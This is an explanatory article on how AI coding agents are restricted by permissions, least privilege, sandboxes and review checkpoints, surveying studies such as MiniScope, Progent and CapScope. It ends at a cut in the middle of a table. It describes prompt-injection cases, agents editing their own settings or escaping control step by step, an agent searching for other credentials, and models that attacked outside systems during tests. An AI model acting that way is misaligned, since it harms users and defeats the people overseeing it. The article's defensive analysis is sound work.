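# Limits on what AI agents may access and change about themselves, and the review of their actions

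## What an AI agent is and why its access is limited

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it work towards a goal in several steps, taking actions such as running commands or sending email. While a chatbot replies with text for a person to act on, an agent can edit the file or buy the ticket itself. The best-documented agents write software, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Much of the evidence on how to limit agents comes from these products.

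An agent usually starts with the same access as the person who launches it, which on a programmer's computer is broad. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access the project's files and run any command the user could run in the terminal, a text interface for controlling the computer. An agent that can run tests this way may also be able to delete a database.

Companies therefore limit agents in three ways. Permissions restrict which actions an agent may take, limits on self-modification restrict what it may change about itself, and review checkpoints block certain steps until a person or another model approves them.

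### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that it becomes an agent only when other software gives it tools to act with and memory to carry work from one step to the next. Engineers call this software the harness.

The model and the harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do one thing, such as run a command in a particular folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.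 A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the turn ends.

The model can act on the computer only through the harness, so the harness can refuse a call before it runs. The model receives the rejection as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Once a command is running, the harness no longer controls each thing the command does, so many products also use a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts access to files and the network.

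Much of what people attribute to a model depends on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments on harmful behaviour, in which OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with a released product's harness and instructions instead of a research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to only one evaluation.

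### One task, call by call

"Fix the failing tests" is a routine request to a coding agent. Tests are short programs that check whether the rest of the software behaves as intended. In Anthropic's worked example, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the login code and its tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three then pass. The table lists these five tool calls and a sixth that the user might ask for next. The last column shows how Claude Code's auto mode treats each call. In this mode, an automated reviewer (a second model) decides whether certain actions may run. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for terminal sessions.

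| Tool call | Harm it could do | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Runs whatever the project contains, perhaps including a connection to a live database | Reviewer checks it, unless the user has a rule allowing this exact command |
| 2. Read the login code | None directly, but the file may contain planted instructions | Runs without review |
| 3. Read the tests | As for call 2 | Runs without review |
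| 4. Edit the login code | Faulty or insecure code; the agent could also weaken a test until it passes | Runs without review |
| 5. Run the tests again | Runs code that the agent has just written | As for call 1 |
| 6. Send the fix to the team's shared copy | Affects other people's work | Reviewer checks it, unless a rule already settles the matter |

Reading a file changes nothing on the machine, but the text is added to the prompt and can influence every later call. Edits are easy to reverse because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. The danger in call 4 appears only at call 5. An agent that can write a file and then run it can do anything a program can do, even if the command that starts the program looks harmless. Anthropic therefore instructs its reviewer to judge the file's contents as well as the command. Call 6 acts outside the computer, and Anthropic warns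 that the saved copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and live websites.

### Why agents take harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of harmful actions by AI agents: overeager help, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials that might work. This behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the search looks like sensible problem-solving. It is still overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, because the user may have kept those credentials for another purpose.

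An agent makes honest mistakes when it misunderstands its surroundings. For example, it may assume a database is a private test copy when a whole team shares it. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads in order to divert it from the user's task. A file might contain a line telling the agent to send the project's stored passwords to an outside web address "for validation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The separation is missing because the agent loop puts the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page in the same prompt. Codex labels each message with a role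 to indicate how much weight it should carry, but relies on the model to follow the label.

Developers cannot train agents to ignore every instruction they come across, because agents need some of them. For example, an agent learns to use a new tool by following its documentation, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never go away entirely and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. For an agent, that largely means limiting what it could reach if an attack succeeded.

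How often the attacks work depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With no reviewer in place, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor's model, and the test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser extensions.

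The remaining cause, a model pursuing goals of its own, has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see it in practice. But the line between this and the other causes is less clear than their list suggests. When Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic at first thought they had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the task itself. Anthropic had the models' written reasoning and still revised its view this much, so a user watching a stream of commands has little chance of identifying the cause correctly. The engineers' approach is to block the harmful action whatever its cause.

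### Where each limit acts

A permission is a rule that allows a named kind of action, blocks it, or makes it wait for approval. The harness applies the rule after the model requests an action and before the action runs. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. A prompt telling an agent never to delete files affects what it tries to do, but a rule against a deletion command makes the harness refuse that command even if the model requests it.

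Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, skills, settings, tools, harness code or model weights. Limits on self-modification protect these parts because they shape later rounds of the agent's loop. Some self-modification is routine. Claude Code keeps a file of notes that the agent writes and loads the start of that file into each new session, so a note can affect later work. A change to the settings file can matter more, because that file may hold the agent's permissions. For this reason, auto mode sends edits of certain protected files to the reviewer even when a user's own rule would have allowed them.

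Review checkpoints pause the loop until somebody approves the next step. A checkpoint can come before a single tool call, as in the table, or earlier, after the agent has made a plan but before it acts. It can also come at the end, when a colleague reads the finished changes before they go live.

An agent that can edit its own permissions is, in effect, not limited by them. Christodorescu and colleagues apply tamper resistance, an established principle of computer security, to this problem. Under this principle, a program must not be able to alter the part of the system that checks its requests or the policy they are checked against. One of their case studies is Amp, a coding agent that could change its own settings file. An attacker could plant text that led Amp to add commands to the list of those that ran automatically.

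An agent can also escape control gradually. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to change files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who looked at any one of these changes alone might see nothing alarming.

Permissions do little to prevent overreach, even when no agent can tamper with them. A rule can allow or forbid deleting branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, but it cannot determine whether a user who says "clean up old branches" means the ones on their own machine or the ones the whole team shares. A reviewer has to judge what the user wanted before the command runs. Reviewing the finished work is good enough for a bad edit to a file, but by then a deleted database may be unrecoverable and a leaked password is already exposed.

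Reviewers also make mistakes, and when they do, the other limits have to work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its own security tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

### Misses and false blocks

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it blocks.

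Suppose an agent proposes 1,020 actions in a week, of which 20 are harmful and 1,000 are legitimate. The reviewer lets through 3 of the harmful actions, a miss rate of 15%, and blocks 50 of the legitimate ones, a false-block rate of 5%. Because harmful actions are rare, about three in four of the 67 blocks (17 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones) are mistaken, even though the false-block rate is low.

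A more suspicious reviewer might let through only 1 of the 20 harmful actions but block 120 of the 1,000 legitimate ones. The miss rate would fall to 5%, and the false-block rate would rise to 12%. Lowering one rate usually raises the other, because harmful and legitimate actions can look the same. For example, the command that deletes a shared branch is the same whether or not the user wanted the branch gone. A reviewer that blocks more of these doubtful actions will stop some legitimate ones along with the harmful ones.

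Measurements of Claude Code's reviewer show the same pattern. The reviewer first runs a quick check with instructions to block when in doubt, then a slower one that reasons about whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour.

| Reviewer | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
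| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

By design, the slower check can only remove false blocks and add misses, because it reviews only the actions that the quick check flagged and can release them. The size of the change is much less certain than its direction, because with 52 cases a single action moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

The trade-off depends on what the reviewer knows. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions of the versions tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. More information may reduce both kinds of error by helping the reviewer distinguish cases that would otherwise look alike. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it gave the reviewer more facts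 about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The company warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. It didn't publish a false-block rate for this change, so it is hard to say whether false blocks increased.

Blocking a safe action often does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, whereas allowing a harmful one may do permanent damage. This is a reason to prefer a strict reviewer, but not one so strict that it often sends decisions back to the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users already approve 97% of its permission prompts, a sign of approval fatigue.

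## Permissions and least privilege

A permission determines whether the harness carries out a request from the model. This is separate from the model's competence, its tools and its instructions. To delete a branch of a project's code, for example, the model must be competent enough to work out the right command, and its tools must let it express that command. Engineers call what a tool makes possible an affordance. The model may also have an instruction, such as "never delete a branch without asking", which affects what it attempts.

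Developers often treat an agent's access to a tool as permission to use it in any way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits common agent frameworks, the ready-made kits developers use to build harnesses. By default, these frameworks control which tools a model has but do not check each call. An agent given an email tool to send a weekly report can therefore send any message to anyone.

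An agent's authority is every effect that the surrounding system lets it produce at a given moment. This can be much broader than its listed permissions. For example, an agent with permission to run a project's tests also has the authority to do whatever the test files do.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code uses allow, ask and deny rules to control permissions. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as it stood in May 2026, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. The harness asks the user in the default mode and, in a stricter mode, refuses anything the user has not approved in advance.

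Suppose a team allows all commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but adds an ask rule for merging branches and a deny rule for pushing (sending changes to the team's shared copy). The agent can read the project's history freely, must wait for approval before merging, and cannot push, even though the broad allow rule also matches a push. But if the team later wants to let the agent push to one harmless branch, adding an allow rule won't help, because the deny rule still matches first.

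Rules for terminal commands match them against text patterns, which can easily be too broad. An asterisk stands for any run of characters, including spaces, so a rule for git commands that end in "main" covers pushing to the main branch as well as looking at it. Claude Code checks each part of a combined command separately, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another attached to it. But Anthropic says that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are fragile, because people can write the same web address or option in many ways.

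A rule that allows any Python command allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files, contact websites or start other programs. Deny rules only partly limit this. A rule against reading a password file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to the common file commands it recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for that case. Programs whose purpose is to run other commands cause the same problem, and the advice for them is to write one rule for each inner command.

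Permissions also accumulate. When a user answers a prompt for a terminal command with "Yes, don't ask again", Claude Code saves that permission permanently for the project, so it still applies during later tasks that may not need it.

### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage a mistake or an attack can do. The principle is fairly easy to apply to a program with a fixed job. The developer of a backup program knows which folders the program has to read and which disk it has to write to, and can set those permissions once.

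Each request gives an agent a new task, usually in ordinary language. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. They concede that this minimum is often unknown in advance, which makes the definition hard to enforce.

People don't write a policy for each request, so they use ready-made bundles of access. The usual way to let an app act on an online account is OAuth, a standard in which the user grants the app one or more "scopes", each covering a set of operations. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that such a grant covers a whole kind of operation, such as making transfers, even when the user asked only for one transfer of $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable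 because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to grant too much access by giving agents many tools and credentials at the start.

The same survey divides least privilege into levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data it returns, and what a sub-agent inherits. An agent can satisfy the principle at one level and violate it at another. For example, the agent with the weekly report may have only one tool but can still use it to write to the wrong person.

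The authority a task needs can also change partway through. An agent investigating a fault may only need to read files until it finds the cause, and then need to edit a file nobody expected it to change. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends using credentials that expire automatically and granting extra access only when it is needed. This shortens the time an agent holds too much authority, but somebody still has to decide whether each request for more is justified.

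### "Clean up old branches"

The request to clean up old branches involves all of these difficulties. It leaves open whose branches the user means and what counts as "old". The table lists narrow grants that could complete the task under different readings, and a broad one that people might give for convenience. A merged branch is one whose changes are already part of another branch, usually the main version, so deleting it loses little.

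| Grant | What the user might have meant | What the grant still permits |
|---|---|---|
| List branches and the dates of their last changes | Only the first step of any reading | Reading the project's history |
| Delete named branches on this computer, if merged | My finished work | Deleting a branch that is on the list by mistake |
| Delete any merged branch on this computer | My finished work, without a list | Deleting a long-lived branch that the user still works from |
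| Delete named branches on this computer, merged or not | My abandoned experiments | Destroying the only copy of unfinished work |
| Delete named branches in the shared copy | The team's old branches | Removing a branch that a colleague still uses |
| Push anything to the shared copy | The team's old branches | Uploading new code, overwriting colleagues' work, deleting any shared branch |

The last row is tempting because git deletes a shared branch with a form of the push command. A rule that allows all pushes therefore lets the agent delete branches, but it also allows everything else a push can do.

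No one could have written the narrow grants when the user made the request, because they name branches the agent had not yet listed. A sensible sequence is to let the agent list the branches and show the user which ones look old, then grant it permission to delete those the user confirms. This interrupts the user at least once, but a question about particular branches is easier to judge than one about a command. Even the narrowest grant depends on the list being correct.

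### How research systems derive narrow permissions

Several research groups have tried to produce such grants automatically. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any task, it reads each service's documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope permits everything that another permits and more, it goes above the other.
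2. The agent starts with no permissions. When a request arrives, the agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it expects to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. It minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all scopes *v*, where *x*(*v*) is 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if not, on condition that the selected scopes cover every call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.
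4. If the plan needs scopes the agent does not have, the user can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
5. A checker compares every call with the granted scopes and only then attaches the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

The solver is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorized by any of several scopes, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the best combination.

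Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with an agent that has to answer an email. The user grants the agent read-only access so it can read the message, which contains a planted instruction to delete the email after replying. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can recognise that something is wrong and refuse. If the user had already granted full access, no request would have appeared.

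The evaluation used ten real applications, but language models wrote the user requests. When Zhu and colleagues asked proprietary models to choose the smallest permissions themselves, the models reached 70–83% of the solver's optimum, and open models reached 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of cases needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user. The study measured permission size, delay and user effort, but not how often attacks succeeded. Its security claim is that the design keeps every call within the granted scopes, and it uses the same reasoning to claim that ordinary tasks run undisturbed.

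Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write finer rules. A Progent policy can specify the arguments of a call, for example that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. In the version of May 2026, the system goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. It has not yet seen anything an attacker could have planted.
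2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. If it blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
3. After each call, a language model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call. If the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver for logical formulas compares the policies. Writing A(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows, it tests whether A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), meaning that the new policy *P*′ allows nothing the old one did not.
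5. If the test succeeds, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy must expand to allow both. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages sent to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that updates the policy follows this instruction, adding the email tool would be another expansion, which an approver can refuse.

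On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed its legitimate tasks about as well as before, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

They ran these tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore didn't depend on careful approvers, but they also aren't evidence that the approval step helps. The first policy alone reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the system fixed before the agent read any untrusted text.

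*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, an outside review from March 2026, warned that planted text could lead Progent's update step to loosen the policy. Progent's May version requires approval for every loosening, which addresses the problem only if somebody examines the request. The review's other objections still apply. A policy protects only as well as its rules fit the task, and Progent checks tool calls, so it doesn't stop an agent from giving the user false information.

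MiniScope does not rely on a model to judge which permissions are smallest, but it can't distinguish between calls within a scope, so a user who lets the agent send one reply also lets it message anyone else. Progent can restrict the recipient, but a language model has to write the right restriction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating such mechanisms and argues for measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Neither MiniScope's nor Progent's results cover all three.

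A single policy for the whole task can also be too broad. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding task in which one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. Text planted in the test output tells the agent to replace a security key in the source code. The editing sub-agent needs permission to change source files, so a shared policy gives the same permission to the sub-agent that reads the planted text. The paper's system, CapScope, first sets an upper limit on access for the task, using the user's request and the names of the project's files but not their contents. It then gives each sub-agent a separate share of that access, which might be a single file instead of a whole source folder.

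Bouras and colleagues tested five Python repair tasks with text planted in five kinds of places. The harmful action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 for the others. The sample is small, but the results suggest that dividing authority can stop many attacks with little effect on the number of repairs completed. An allowed test command can still run harmful code from the project itself, so the researchers also consider a sandbox necessary.

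### Whether models choose narrow authority themselves

All of these systems restrict an agent from outside. They would need to block less if models preferred narrow authority on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models do this in 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

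The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one it had. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. All eleven are older than the best models available now.

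Failures led to much of the high-privilege tool use. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that rarely uses high-privilege tools when everything works may therefore use them much more often during an outage. Models were also more likely to take administrator powers or skip a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer actions that remove obstacles when they run into difficulty.

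Agents might choose over-privileged tools partly because they have to infer each tool's power from its description. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026, with a label on each tool stating its privilege. The label reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while an irrelevant label in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege label mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to follow least privilege. Even in the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

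Writing a policy is harder than choosing among six ready-made tools. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked them to state which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. People had reviewed the correct answers, and the researchers tested whether each policy let the task succeed and whether it let attacks through. Leading models often left out access that the task needed and, in the same policy, granted access that it didn't need, including to sensitive files. Making the models more cautious would therefore reduce the unneeded access but lead them to leave out more of the access that tasks need.

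More reasoning did not help either, because it only made each model more consistent in its own error, whether that was granting too much access or too little. Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps, first simulating the task to list everything it would need and then checking each entry for a reason to keep it. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

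Training may also discourage agents from using more authority than a task requires. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model with penalties for doing so. The share of runs that succeeded but used too much authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the models from the other two completed about 86% of tasks safely.

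*From Procedures to Permissions* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a model trained to decide what its sub-agents may access. In a task about a disputed boundary, the untrained model gave the sub-agent for legal questions a whole folder of documents, while the trained model gave it only the file it needed. The trained model completed the task in all five attempts and the untrained model in four, so in this one case narrower access did not prevent the model from completing the task. Tu and Tu regard such training as an addition to permissions and sandboxes, since a trained preference can still fail on any given call.

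### When there is no smallest grant

All of this work assumes that we can tell which of two grants is smaller. The difficulty in the branch example was that the request had several meanings, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that the smallest grant can be undefined even when the task is exact.

Under Xu's definition, one grant is smaller than another if the operations it permits are a strict subset of the other's. A grant is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller grant is. A task can have more than one minimal grant. For example, there are two for reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data. The other is Google's read-only credential, which permits 565 operations across 27 services. An administrator worried about damage would choose the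 read-only credential, while one worried about leaks might choose the first grant.

To measure how common this is, Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had competing minimal grants, depending on the type of authorisation. The highest figure is based on only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu derived the tasks from the structure of the tables, not from records of agents at work, so the percentages describe the permission systems and may not match how often agents encounter the problem.

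Some of the ties are easy to break in practice. One Microsoft task has two minimal grants, one reaching 355 endpoints (addresses at which programs can request an operation) and the other 11. Neither grant contains the other, but most administrators would readily pick the second. Microsoft's own four-level privilege scale doesn't help them choose, because it gives both grants the highest level. Counting does not settle every case either. Xu ranked competing grants by number of operations, number of operations that change something, number of services reached, and administrative powers. For 28.7% of the competing Google pairs, at least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

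This changes how to read the earlier results. MiniScope's solver always returns an answer because it minimises the number of permitted operations. On the BigQuery task, that rule would favour the grant that can change data. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios with an ambiguous difference in privilege, so their rates apply only to cases with a clear right answer. Progent, like Xu, compares policies by subset, and it treats a new policy as an expansion if it permits anything the old one did not. Switching from the BigQuery grant that can change data to the read-only one would therefore need approval, although many people would call it a reduction.

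Least privilege still rules out any sufficient grant that permits strictly more than another sufficient grant, and models seem able to follow that rule when they can see the options. Six leading models, choosing from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants, picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, the list contained another grant that was at least as good as the one picked on all four of Xu's measures. Where several minimal grants remain, somebody has to decide which harm matters more, because least privilege doesn't settle that. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

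## Limits enforced outside the model

A developer can state the limits on what an agent may do in its prompt or have software outside the model enforce them. Only the software can stop a forbidden action that the model attempts anyway.

### Asking and enforcing

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. It recommends using prompts to guide a model and hard mechanisms to enforce any rule that ordinary software can check. Software can enforce a ban on writing outside a folder, for example, but a developer has to rely on a model to apply a rule against flattering the user.

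Developers often leave rules in the prompt that code could check. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how agent software specifies constraints on each call to a language model. The programs enforced 78% of all their constraints in code, but they never checked 67% of the constraints they placed in prompts. Code could have checked 268 of those unchecked constraints, such as a limit on the length of a list.

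Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something still has some probability of doing it, which depends on what the model reads. If a model refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for one of the 1% it accepts.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested how well a prompt enforces a limit. Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed actions five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the harmful commands Jing had disguised to get around rules. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, and it treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

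These percentages would probably be lower with a person present. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request, and GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its decisions. The models were also inconsistent, which this counting method doesn't explain. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

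Programs can also ignore settings meant to restrict them. In the first version of Codex's sandbox for Windows, OpenAI's engineers tried to block internet access by changing settings that networking programs usually consult. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* calls this protection "advisory", because a program that didn't consult those settings would get past the block even without trying to evade it. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the engineers had hoped to avoid.

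### Complete mediation

A limit holds only if every protected action must pass a check. Security engineers call this complete mediation, a principle from the same 1975 work as least privilege. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the check must apply to every attempt, not just the first. An agent that had permission to read a file yesterday may have lost that permission since.

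Permission rules in a harness check the command that starts a project's tests, but not what the tests then do. On an ordinary computer, the operating system has to check those actions, because every file access and network connection passes through it.

Some agents have no obvious point at which to enforce a limit. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website. An action can be recognised from these messages whatever clicks led to it. Someone still has to write rules for each site's messages, and predicting the right rules from a user's request remains an open problem.

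### How a sandbox confines a command

A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox relies on this. The harness has the operating system start a command with reduced rights, and the system checks each of the command's requests against those rights. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives git, test runners and package managers (programs that install other software) as examples. If a test command launches a script and the script launches git, all three are under the same restrictions.

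The restrictions cover files, network access and system rights:

- **Files.** The sandbox specifies which folders a command may read and which it may change. In Claude Code, a user can make a password file unreadable to every sandboxed command, including the Python scripts that permission rules miss.
- **Network.** On Linux, Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no network connection of their own. They can reach the internet only through a relay program outside the sandbox, which compares each destination with a list of allowed sites. A program that doesn't use the relay can't connect at all.
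- **System rights.** A command could escape its limits by getting an unrestricted program to act for it. On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from launching or controlling other applications.

The two leading coding agents have similar boundaries but different defaults, as their documentation shows.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
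| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Changing files | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project folder and any folders the user adds |
| Network | Each new site needs approval | Off until the user turns it on |
| When a command needs more access | The agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox | The agent asks for approval |

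Both products allow a sandboxed command to read stored passwords unless the user has hidden them. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so it restricts only those the user names. This makes the network limit more important, because a program that has read a password can do less harm if it can't send the password anywhere.

A sandbox works regardless of how the model behaves, so a product can let routine commands run inside it without requiring the user's approval each time. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce approval fatigue. Internally, OpenAI prohibits using Codex in the mode with no sandbox and requires approval for connections to unfamiliar sites.

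Claude Code's sandbox covers only terminal commands and the programs they start, so it doesn't provide complete mediation for the agent as a whole. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Some helper programs, including those that connect to outside tools, run with the user's full access. Anthropic calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". To put everything behind one boundary, it advises running Claude Code itself inside a container or a virtual machine, which isolates the whole program.

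### Separation of duties

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but not whether the command should run in the first place. Separation of duties is a principle from accounting under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Jing applied it to agents by dividing the path from proposal to execution among four roles:

1. The planner drafts an action. It can submit either the text of a command or a structured form that states the operation, the full location of each file and any other details.
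2. The policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
3. The executor runs only actions that have approval, and checks the approval again first.
4. The auditor reads the log of decisions and actions on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. The structured form lets the gate compare the operation and the file directly with its rules, which avoids the weakness of text patterns.

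Jing tested eight variants of the system on 313 cases. The cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised harmful commands, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults, such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised commands could not have run on any system, so the main comparison uses the other 117. The table shows the variants that Jing considers comparable on those commands.

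| Variant | Disguised harmful commands that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
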